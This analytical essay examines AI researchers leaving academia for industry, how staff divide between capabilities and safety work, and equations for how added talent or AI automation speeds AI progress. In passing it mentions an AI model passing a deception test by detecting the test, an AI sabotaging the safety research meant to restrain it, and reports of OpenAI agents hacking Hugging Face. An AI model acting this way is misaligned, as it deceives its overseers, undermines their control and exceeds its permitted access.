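AI companies were hiring scientists from universities long before their systems could prove theorems. In 2012 AlexNet, a program by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, showed how well deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, could recognise images. Google bought a start-up that had grown out of Hinton's laboratory the next year, and all three joined the company. Yann LeCun of New York University went to run Facebook's AI laboratory, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google's cloud business.

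These people left universities after 2012 because companies offered them things that universities couldn't. Their moves show how strongly AI companies attract experts even when automation hasn't taken over the experts' old work.

### Hiring from universities since 2012

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked scientific papers to confidential US employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Industry employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Moves out of universities sped up after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Young researchers joining large, long-established firms account for most of the increase. The paper counts every employer outside higher education as industry, so a charity that studies AI safety is in the same category as Google.

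A count based on publications puts far fewer researchers in industry. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, tracked 60,701 AI researchers through the affiliations on their papers. Only 3% had spent their whole observed career in industry, and another 8% had moved there from academia. The sample isn't limited to the United States and excludes anyone who could be observed for less than five years, but the gap probably exists mainly because company researchers publish little. Akcigit and colleagues found that people who moved to industry for good wrote 65% fewer papers a year, which means many of them would largely disappear from a publication record when they changed jobs.

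Companies recruited heavily from top universities and among highly cited researchers. A quarter of AI researchers' moves out of the five highest-ranked universities in the Nature Index, which measures natural science research, were to companies. The estimates of Jurowetzki and colleagues imply that a researcher with ten times as many citations as an otherwise similar colleague was about 2.4 times as likely to leave for industry in a given year. Deep learning researchers were about 76% more likely to leave than others, but only 19% more likely than others with similar citations, output and connections. Companies seem to have wanted influential researchers at least as much as deep learning expertise.

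The gap between top pay in industry and academia widened over the same period. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after inflation, while pay for the best-paid academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. In Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's theory, the most talented people crowd into one industry only if pay there rises steeply with ability. But researchers who moved from academia to industry gained much less on average than the headlines suggest. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

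Companies also offered data, computing power and the chance to put an idea in front of millions of users. Akcigit and colleagues cite Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who document industry's growing dominance over both the inputs and the outputs of AI research. A researcher who trains large models can't do her work at a university without enough chips, even if it offers her a higher salary.

After the move, researchers obtained over six times as many patents a year, but from a very low base. The share who obtained a patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each mover with a similar researcher who stayed in academia. Relative to those who stayed, movers' citations rose at first and then fell the longer they spent in industry. It is hard to tell from this whether they did less important work or published less of it.

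Universities lost teachers as well as researchers. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) identified 211 AI professors in North America who left their universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018, and examined 504 graduates who had founded AI start-ups. When the number of tenured professors leaving four to six years before a class graduated was one standard deviation above average, nearly 5% fewer of its members founded AI companies, and those who did raised about 20% less early funding. Departures in the three years before graduation had no clear effect, probably because students had already learned from those professors.

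The most likely explanation is that students learned less about AI after the professors left. A general decline at these universities is less likely, because the departures had no visible effect on graduates' other software start-ups, and the universities still attracted as many doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships. The harm therefore appeared years later and fell on people who had not moved, so comparing a professor's output before and after the move would miss it.

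### How many people work on each side

It is much harder to say how AI researchers divide between capabilities and safety, because employment records show a scientist's employer but not her research topic.

In March, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

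The 11,000 employees include lawyers, salespeople and accountants, so the 96.6% who aren't in safety jobs don't all do capabilities research. If a third of the staff did capabilities research, they would outnumber safety staff by about ten to one. If only a tenth did, the ratio would be about three to one. Olson's definition of a safety job is unclear and might cover people who remove abusive content or write policy papers.

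*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* provides a second count, which covers the whole field. It lists every known organisation working on AI safety and estimates each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and publications. The total was about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy, compared with 300 and 100 in a similar count in 2022. On these figures, technical safety research grew by about 26% a year, though some of that growth may come from including organisations that the earlier count missed.

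Readers of the analysis found errors that made its count too high in some places and too low in others. One reader worked at a research centre listed with 25 people and thought only about a quarter of its work concerned the risks of advanced AI. That reader also asked why the list seemed to treat Google DeepMind differently from other AI companies. However, the method leaves out people who spend only part of their week on safety, and large companies may have many of them. If this count and Olson's were both right, four companies would employ over 60% of the world's technical safety researchers, but the two counts use definitions that differ too much for that share to be reliable.

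A third measure is the share of a company's published research that concerns safety. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* compares this share at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's share appeared to be rising and Google DeepMind's rising slightly, but the margins of error were so wide that the companies were hard to tell apart. Companies have good commercial reasons to publish safety results and keep better training methods secret, so this measure probably overstates how much of their research is on safety.

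All three counts depend on how they classify work that, like Ono's at Axiom, serves both capabilities and safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm that nobody asked for and easier to sell. A tool that reveals what a neural network has learned can expose deception or show an engineer why the network performs badly. One test is whether a company that cared only about sales would still pay for the work. By that test, a good deal of what companies call safety research might count as capabilities research. The test is strict, though, because work that makes money can still prevent a disaster.

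### Pay, computing power and open posts

New PhD graduates can now earn what only famous professors earned a decade ago. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that some are offered salaries in the high six figures and even seven figures. According to Gofman and Jin, OpenAI paid Sutskever, already one of the best-known people in the field, more than $1.9 million in 2016.

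These figures compare companies with universities, not capabilities with safety. A company that employs both kinds of researcher can pay them similarly, and may have to if they could do each other's jobs. The pay gap is probably widest between AI companies and the charities, universities and government bodies that do safety research. A safety researcher at one of these organizations may therefore give up far more pay than one at OpenAI.

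The capabilities side has enormous resources. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing and holds $131 billion in cash. On his reading, its business plan centers on building AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that effort fails.

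Researchers cost little compared with such sums. If each of Olson's 373 safety staff cost $1 million a year, the total would be about 0.3% of the cash that Anthropic alone holds. The large companies have few safety posts, but they could afford many more if their leaders wanted them and could find people to fill them. Computing power is a more serious limit, because a chip that runs a safety experiment can't train the next model at the same time. None of these figures shows how the companies divide their chips.

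Technical safety has plenty of beginners but too few experienced people who can lead a project and supervise them. Many of the fellowships that prepare researchers for this work accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and about 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026, several times the number of technical posts that existed a year earlier. Because supervisors are scarce, employers hold out for recruits who need little help. Organisations also struggle to hire senior managers. AI may be making the shortage worse by taking over the work that beginners used to learn on.

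### Which side should attract freed experts

A talented physicist or mathematician whose old work has mostly been automated could end up in capabilities research even without a strong wish to, for several reasons. There are more jobs. Companies know how to judge her, since they can see within weeks whether her idea made a model cheaper to train or raised its score on a test. She can see it too, which matters to people who have spent their lives on problems with definite answers. And if she worries about AI, she can tell herself that her choice makes no difference. "If I don't do it, they're going to do it" is how Jasmine Sun, who has studied the culture of the AI industry, described this attitude to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

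That reasoning is weaker for an elite researcher than for anyone else. If a company can replace an ordinary engineer in a month, her refusal changes little. But companies pay some researchers millions because they believe nobody else would do as well, and if they are right, those researchers are wrong to think they are replaceable.

The first reason to work on safety is fear of catastrophe, which motivated Tsimerman and which many mathematicians now share. Researchers who have just seen AI automate their speciality will also want work that it won't automate next year. Much of safety research has no agreed measure of success. For example, a model that passes a test for deception may be honest, or it may have detected the test. If AI improves fastest where results are easy to check, human judgement should stay valuable longer in safety research than in most capabilities research.

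The lack of clear measures in safety research protects researchers from automation, which should draw experts to the field. But it also makes it hard for them to know whether they are good at the work, and hard for employers to choose among 50 applicants. This is one reason the field has so few posts for them.

### Which research AI speeds up first

AI will probably speed up most kinds of capabilities research before most kinds of safety research. To make training more efficient, for example, an agent can try thousands of small changes, measure the cost after each and keep the ones that help. Building software that lets a model use tools is similar, and both tasks are mostly engineering. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to automate these tasks and plenty of their own data to train agents on.

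Safety research is more mixed. Agents can already do much of the engineering for tests of dangerous abilities and for systems that stop an untrustworthy model from doing damage. They will probably help least with the theory of how to make a powerful system share its makers' aims, where progress depends on new ideas and is hard to recognise. Safety research also has a problem that no other science has, because an AI with bad aims might quietly sabotage the work intended to restrain it.

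If chips are the main limit on AI research, however, the lead for capabilities should be smaller, and perhaps there will be none. Suppose a project on basic training methods spends 60% of its time on large experiments that have to wait for chips. Automating everything else would make the project at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. For a theoretical safety project that spends only 10% of its time on experiments, automation could make the work up to ten times as fast, but only once AI can do the thinking.

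The order in which AI speeds up research areas may also matter less than it seems, because a large enough jump in AI's abilities could speed up all of them within a few months. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence against the idea that theory comes last, although Lean could check that proof. Mathematicians who enter safety research hope to turn vague questions about AI systems into precise ones. Where they succeed, the answers will also be easier to check, so AI will be able to do their new job sooner.

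If capabilities work speeds up first, the people it frees would be unusually good recruits for safety. An engineer who has trained large models already knows the systems and could switch more easily than a number theorist. But automation hasn't freed many of these people so far. OpenAI's researchers already hand much of their work to agents, yet Mentat notes that in March the company was reportedly planning to nearly double its total staff during the year. As in Fourie's model of the laboratory, cheaper research seems to have made the company want more of everything, including people.

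### What researchers have done so far

The record since 2001 supports, though only indirectly, the view that top researchers will go into capabilities work. Researchers went where they could get better pay and more chips, mostly to large firms, and only a small share of the staff at today's leading AI companies work on safety. The safety field has grown quickly, but from a tiny base. If the four companies that Olson studied grew by 10%, they would add about 1,100 people, as many as the 2025 count found in the whole safety field.

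The moves of 2026 are harder to assign to either capabilities or safety. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that several researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week. On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the following days public attention to the risk surged and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

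So concern about AI doesn't always add to safety research. When a safety researcher resigns in protest, her company has one fewer, at least until it replaces her. She may still do more good by leaving, if people listen. Coxon probably reached more of the public with one post than most safety researchers do with all their papers. But he shouldn't get credit for the calls for a slowdown. They came within days of OpenAI's release of a much stronger model, and news that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face was already getting public attention.

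Others have stayed and pushed for change from inside their companies. Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that researchers said the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that by October elite researchers were leading a revolt at their own companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Elite researchers have more power to do this than most employees because a company that has spent millions to recruit them doesn't want to lose them to a competitor.

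If these efforts succeed, someone counted under capabilities could do more for safety than many people counted under safety. The physicists who built the hydrogen bomb and then argued for a test ban are a precedent, and so is Oppenheimer, though he lost his access. However, Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's public filing that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Researchers who persuade their own management to slow down may therefore find that it still waits for other companies to do the same.

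The evidence suggests that most experts who move into AI will go to companies, and that most of those will do capabilities work. A larger share of the most famous and secure experts may choose safety, as Tsimerman did, but there are too few such cases to estimate how much larger.

### Economists and other destinations

Some experts go to AI companies to work on neither capabilities nor safety. Between May and July 2026, Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. All three are economists who study how AI affects jobs and growth, and all took leave from their universities rather than resigning. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, says they and other academics were drawn by better pay and possibly shares, data that nobody outside the company can see, vast computing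 power and a chance to work on what the companies call the world's most urgent problem.

The companies wanted economists because voters and politicians were worried about jobs, and the automation of economics explains little of this hiring. A respected professor brings some of her independence with her, but she may lose it in the job. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He compared the academics to climate researchers at Exxon. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on workers, expects the new recruits to push their companies to release more data, but she worries that few other trusted experts remain outside the companies.

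Data on how people use chatbots may be less useful than outsiders assume. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI until May, had pressed the company to share figures on ChatGPT use. She later had to explain to policymakers that a worker's conversations with a chatbot can't show whether an AI agent is about to replace him. They would need to know what his employer plans to do, and an economist can study employers from a university.

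Companies can also influence people they haven't hired. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks that many of his former colleagues at MIT had some thought of working at Anthropic, and that such hopes can narrow what academics study and recommend. He has said publicly that he will never work for a big technology company. The worry applies to safety research too. In December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its work on AI ethics, after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Nearly 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her.

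Start-ups are another destination, and a large one for professors. Of the 211 AI professors whom Gofman and Jin identified, 62 left to found companies and 149 took jobs in industry. Akcigit and colleagues give an example from their own field, the economist Douglas Hanley, who gave up a tenured post at the University of Pittsburgh to start an AI company. Founders are difficult to classify because a start-up that sells AI to hospitals, for example, may add nothing to the most advanced models but still adds to the demand that pays for them.

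Many experts will stay in science, as most structural biologists did after AlphaFold2. Finance, the best-known destination for physicists who left their field, seems to matter less here, since the recent rise in departures from academic AI was to information and professional services. Jurowetzki and colleagues also found a steady flow of researchers from companies back to universities, smaller than the flow out but still substantial, and they suggest that some academics try industry and don't like it.

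Others never fully leave academia. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics earn a growing share of their income from second jobs, and the true share is higher because the study's records leave out most consulting. In most data, a professor who also advises an AI company would appear not to have moved.

### When posts matter more than preferences

If 1,000 experts want to do safety research and employers have 300 jobs, 700 will go elsewhere, however much they care about safety. The table shows what happens when either number changes.

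| Experts who want safety work | Posts | Do safety research | Go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 550 |
| 250 | 450 | 250 | 0 |

While safety posts are scarce, a campaign that persuades 500 more experts to care about safety adds nobody to the field. It may even add people to capabilities work. If half of those who miss out on a safety post take capabilities jobs at AI companies, where they can at least work near the problem, then 300 of the first 1,000 experts end up in safety and 350 in capabilities. After the campaign, the number in capabilities rises to 600, while the number in safety stays at 300. The 150 extra posts in the third row bring 150 more people into safety.

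More applicants let employers choose better ones, but a brilliant recruit who takes one of the 300 posts displaces someone else. If she would produce five good results in a few years and the person she displaced would have produced three, the field gains two results.

A researcher who moves into safety adds far more if she brings a post with her or creates new ones. A tenured professor who switches to safety research doesn't take anybody's job, because her university already pays her. A good supervisor may add even more. Suppose the 300 posts consist of 60 senior researchers who each supervise four juniors. Another ten senior researchers would make room for 40 more juniors, who would otherwise have no supervisor. This is the strongest argument for moving elite researchers into safety, but a famous mathematician is senior in mathematics and may need a year or two before she can supervise anyone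 in her new field.

Companies can create more posts, donors can pay for them and founders can start new organisations. The safety field's past growth depended on people doing these things. But each takes time, and if AI takes over much of the research within a few years, posts that open in 2029 may come too late for the experts freed in 2026.

### Programmes that bring experts into safety

Fellowships are the usual way into AI safety. They give participants a few months' pay, a mentor and a chance to show employers what they can do. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded safety organisations. The founders have a disproportionate effect because they create jobs for others.

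The 80% figure doesn't measure how many people MATS added to the field. MATS rejects nearly all applicants, so its fellows are able and determined, and many would have entered the field without it. Smaller or shorter programmes may place a smaller share of their fellows. If 80% of everyone who finishes a fellowship in 2026 stayed in the field, it would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year, well over its entire size in 2025. The true number is lower because some people complete two or three fellowships, but many of the rest will probably not find a post.

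Most fellowships serve people near the start of their careers, so they do little to ease the shortage of supervisors. A programme for experienced scientists would have to be different, because few professors will compete for a three-month place with a mentor 15 years younger. Tsimerman's new institute suits the way professors work better, but it has no results yet.

Grants can add posts more quickly, since a professor who wins one can hire two students without asking a company for permission or starting a new organisation. But grantmaking is held back partly by a shortage of people who can judge the applications. Only a few dozen people worldwide work full-time on deciding which AI safety projects to fund, and organisations often fill these jobs with junior staff because senior staff are so hard to hire. A donor with $100 million for safety research could need a long time to spend it well.

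Governments employ safety experts too, and around 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for policy work. But some of these posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and most are in a capital city, conditions that company jobs usually lack and that rule out much of the talent. The American-born share of AI researchers in US industry fell by 5.5 percentage points over the period Akcigit and colleagues studied, almost entirely because more came from China and India. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) describes the United States and China as extending their lead in attracting top AI researchers while Europe falters. A Chinese-born engineer in San Francisco who becomes worried about AI can join a company's safety team far more easily than an American government agency, and if the team is full, the same company will probably offer her a job in capabilities.

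## From 2026 on: how much faster extra talent would make AI progress

If thousands of scientists left mathematics, physics and biology for AI companies, the pace of AI progress would rise by a much smaller percentage than the number of AI researchers. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and the problems that remain after each advance are harder. Chad Jones, one of the economists who joined Anthropic in 2026, developed an equation in the 1990s that covers both effects. He wanted to explain why economic growth in rich countries hadn't sped up even though the number of researchers kept rising.

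### The research equation

For AI, the equation is:

*g* = *c* × *R*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

- *g* is the rate of progress, the percentage by which AI software improves in a year.
- *A* is the level the software has reached. It doubles when researchers find a way to get the same performance from half the computing power.
- *R* is effective research input, the number of researchers adjusted for ability and learning time.
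- *λ* is a power, usually below 1, that measures diminishing returns to added researchers.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.
- *c* is a constant that fits the equation to a particular field.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls *λ* the "stepping-on-toes parameter" because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the research input makes progress 41% faster, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. If *β* is also 0.5, the same researchers make progress at 71% of their earlier pace once *A* has doubled.

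*λ* and *β* are difficult to measure separately because in most fields the number of researchers grows while ideas get harder to find, so many pairs of values fit the same history. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that it took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their traditional pace. They assumed a *λ* of 1 in their main estimates and tried 0.75 as an alternative.

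Forecasters of AI progress therefore often estimate the ratio *λ*/*β*, which they call *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Doubling the total effort makes software 32% more efficient at the bottom of that range and 12 times as efficient at the top. The range is too wide for a precise forecast, but the equation still shows which facts matter most.

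### Three uses for 2,000 newcomers

Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, *λ* is 0.5 in both fields, and 2,000 scientists then arrive from other fields. These are invented round numbers, since real headcounts depend heavily on how "researcher" is defined.

| Where the newcomers go | Each newcomer equals | Research input before | Research input after | Progress is faster by |
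|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Half a researcher | 10,000 | 11,000 | 5% |
| Capabilities | Five researchers | 10,000 | 20,000 | 41% |
| Safety | Half a researcher | 1,000 | 2,000 | 41% |

In the first row, each newcomer contributes half as much as an ordinary researcher because of the pivot penalty. In the second, each contributes as much as five ordinary researchers, which is roughly what a company must believe when it pays a recruit five times the normal salary. The industry would have to hire 20,000 newcomers of the first kind to get the same result as in the second row.

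Ability therefore matters a great deal, but it is the number forecasters know least about. A great mathematician could contribute as much as half an AI researcher or as much as five. The scenario in the second row is also hard to achieve, because few people are that good. Only a few dozen Fields medallists are alive, for example, so the other recruits would have to be much less accomplished.

The gains in capabilities also depend on the power *λ*. If it is 0.3, they are 3% and 23% instead of 5% and 41%. If it is 0.75, they are 7% and 68%. People from other fields may overlap less with the existing staff than another 2,000 machine learning graduates would, which would make the true gain larger. But they need help at first, and if each newcomer in the first row takes up a tenth of an experienced researcher's time, the industry loses 200 researchers' worth of work and the gain falls from 5%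 to 4%.

The speed-up also fades, because faster progress brings researchers to harder problems sooner, and these slow them down again. If software would otherwise become three times as efficient every year, and *λ* and *β* are both 0.5, doubling the research input would put the field about three and a half months ahead after a year. Its lead would never exceed about seven and a half months. In the 5% case, the lead would be two weeks after a year and never more than about a month. A single wave of recruits can make advances arrive earlier, but progress can stay faster only if the workforce keeps growing.

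### Why the two 41% gains have different values

Sending half-strength newcomers to safety speeds up that field by 41%, compared with 5% for capabilities. Each percentage is relative to the field's own starting point, which is much smaller for safety, so the eightfold gap doesn't show that sending them to safety does eight times as much good.

Suppose each field's yearly number of useful results equals the square root of its research input. Capabilities researchers produce 100 results a year, and the newcomers would raise this to about 105. Safety researchers produce about 32, and the newcomers would raise this to about 45. So the newcomers would add about 13 results a year if they joined safety or about 5 if they joined capabilities, a ratio of less than three to one.

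Even this comparison treats a safety result and a capabilities result as equally valuable, though there is no common unit for them. The value of safety research also depends on when it arrives, so the same speedup could prevent a catastrophe or make little difference. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI is six years away and the methods needed to control it are eight years away. If safety research goes 41% faster, the methods arrive in 5.7 years, just in time. If the methods were 12 years away, they would still arrive two and a half years too late. If they were only four years away, they would have arrived in time without the newcomers.

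Capabilities research has benefits, such as better medicines, which a comparison should count. It can also leave less time for safety work. If 2,000 people, each as productive as five ordinary researchers, joined capabilities research, the dangerous AI in this example would arrive in a little over four years instead of six.

### When computing power is scarce

A researcher with an idea for a better training method needs chips to test it. If a company hires 2,000 more researchers without adding chips, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

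To include this effect, economists split research input into labour, *L*, and computing power, *K*. If both equal 1 today and matter equally, a standard formula is:

*R* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The symbol *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*. When *σ* is 0, research input equals whichever of the two is scarcer, so extra people without extra chips add nothing.

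The table shows the speed of progress when *λ* is 0.5 and the amount of computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10% more labour | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power left out | 5% faster | 41% faster | 10 times as fast |
| 2 | 2.4% faster | 21% faster | 5.5 times as fast |
| 1 | 2.4% faster | 19% faster | 3.2 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 2.4% faster | 15% faster | 1.4 times as fast |
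| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

Including computing power roughly halves the gain from a small number of newcomers. The gain is then almost the same whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2, but if it is very close to zero, even a few newcomers would be useless without more chips. The elasticity matters a great deal when labour increases a hundredfold, which no movement of scientists could achieve but AI researchers might.

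Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, and their two models gave opposite results. In the main model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas on the most advanced AI systems, the elasticity is about zero. Their data were limited, especially on wages and on how much computing power companies use for research.

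The choice between the models depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Clever people can make progress with few chips if methods that work on a tiny AI model nearly always work on a huge one. But when many good ideas fail at full size, a company has to test them at that size, and hiring more people only lengthens the queue for chips.

Companies also use chips to train new models and run the AI agents that help with research, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates from experiments. An agent that helps a newcomer learn the field may therefore be using chips that an experienced researcher wanted for an experiment. The paper also includes data as a possible bottleneck.

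The shortage need not last, since companies can buy more chips. If labour and computing power both double, progress is 41% faster whatever the elasticity. The best researchers may also reduce the need for chips by knowing which experiments to skip. If one in ten of a team's experiments is useful, and a new leader's judgement raises this to one in five, the team learns as much as it would with twice the chips. This may be the best reason to hire an elite researcher when chips are scarce, but a mathematician who has never trained a large model may take years to develop that judgement.

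### The loop between AI progress and freed experts

Better AI automates more scientific work and frees more experts. Some of them join AI companies and make AI progress faster, which frees still more experts. This feedback loop is very weak with plausible numbers.

Suppose AI normally frees 10,000 experts a year, and a tenth of them go into capabilities research, where each does half as much work as an existing researcher. Suppose also that the 2,000 newcomers in the first example make AI progress 5% faster. If the number of freed experts rises in proportion, AI frees 10,500 that year, and 50 more people go into capabilities research. They add 25 researchers' worth of work to a workforce of 11,000. That speeds up progress by about another tenth of a percent, which frees only about ten more experts.

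For the loop to sustain itself, each 1% increase in speed would have to bring in enough people to add another 1%. With a *λ* of 0.5, this takes 2% more research input, or 440 newcomers if each counts as half a researcher. In the example, a 1% increase in speed brings in 10 newcomers.

Automation might free people in sudden waves, as the upheaval in mathematics suggests. The loop could then be much stronger for a year or two, but the supply of experts is limited. If 100,000 people in the world could be useful in AI research and a tenth of them join, they add the work of 5,000 researchers, and progress is 22% faster than it was with the original 10,000 researchers. If all 100,000 join, it is about two and a half times as fast. After that, only students are left to recruit, and they take many years to become experts.

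Faster AI progress mostly frees the same researchers earlier. Researchers recruited later are also likely to be less useful, because companies hire the most promising candidates first and AI will have improved by then. An AI that can replace a physicist in physics may also be close to replacing her in AI research.

### If AI does the research itself

A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, so the supply isn't limited by the number of people. Each improvement in efficiency lets the company run more copies on the same chips, and those copies can look for further improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that once AI can do all the work of AI research, this loop could lead to a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster even if the number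 of chips stays the same.

Whether it happens depends on *r*. When software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, but their problems have also become harder. If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.25 and the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. Each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, so after ten doublings the next takes half as long as the first. If *β* is 0.6 instead, *r* is 0.83 and each doubling takes 7% longer, so progress slows. Davidson and Houlden use a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes.

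Davidson and Houlden also consider how large the first jump from automation would be and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They think that if AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

Davidson and Houlden say that both papers rely heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence. Past software improvements came while researchers were getting more and better chips every year. If the chips caused part of those improvements, estimates of *r* based on the number of researchers are too high for a world where only the AI workforce grows.

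Whitfill and Wu's results matter most here. If labour and computing power are strong substitutes, a hundredfold increase in AI researchers could greatly speed up progress. If the elasticity of substitution between them is close to zero, the AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past and could keep doing so. But if researchers need to test ideas on ever larger models, they may use the freed computing power for bigger experiments rather than more of them.

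Human experts could matter a lot until shortly before full automation and then very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the transition with tasks that complement each other, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. AI progress increases the research each chip can do and reduces the share of tasks that need a person. If people were still needed for 20% of the work, research could go only five times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. But 10% more experts for those last tasks could then raise total research output by about 10%, because only those tasks would be limiting its speed.

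Once AI can do those tasks too, the experts' advantage disappears. If AI supplies the equivalent of a million researchers, 1,000 more people at full strength add 0.1% to research input and about 0.05% to the speed of AI progress. They could still matter in other ways, such as deciding what the AI researchers should work on or checking whether the results are safe.

If computing power limits progress, experts stay useful for longer, but companies need good judgement more than a large number of experts. An expert can contribute a lot by preventing a useless training run that would have occupied thousands of chips for a month. However, an AI that learned to make such choices would be just as useful and could advise every team at once.

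In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think how soon AI affects society will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

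This only partly contradicts Eth and Davidson, who write about how fast software improves inside an AI company. A hospital may take years to change its procedures, but an AI company can start using a new model for research the day training ends. Slow institutions therefore don't rule out a software intelligence explosion. The gap in open-ended work is a stronger objection, because a company can't fully automate research if its AI is bad at choosing questions and interpreting unclear results.

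On this view, human experts would matter for a long time, and many of the most useful ones would work outside AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues call for institutional reform and think society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. A biologist who helps hospitals prepare for a new disease, or a cryptographer who strengthens a bank's security, may do more good than she would as one of 11,000 capabilities researchers, even though her contribution would be zero in the research equation.

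### How fast AI research was speeding up in late 2026

AI companies had automated a lot of their research by the autumn of 2026, but in one test AI agents still fell far short of human researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents' models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

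The test used just one human invention, and agents might do better with others. The agents also had to work alone, whereas AI companies use agents with people who correct and guide them. Still, the test is direct evidence that those people were contributing something the agents couldn't.

The same month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research and development as a whole, although some parts were becoming automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to guide or contribute to them. Google DeepMind's index of its models' abilities had been rising steadily, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

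In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements could both be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a company's progress might slow if its human researchers worked alone. If AI makes up for this, progress stays steady and AI is still a major reason for it. The company may also have learned more in the weeks between the two statements, since it was releasing new models quickly. But an executive who says his models help build better ones is also advertising them, and the interview contains far less evidence than the October report. The report deserves more weight on what had happened by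 October, though a company also benefits from a reassuring safety report.

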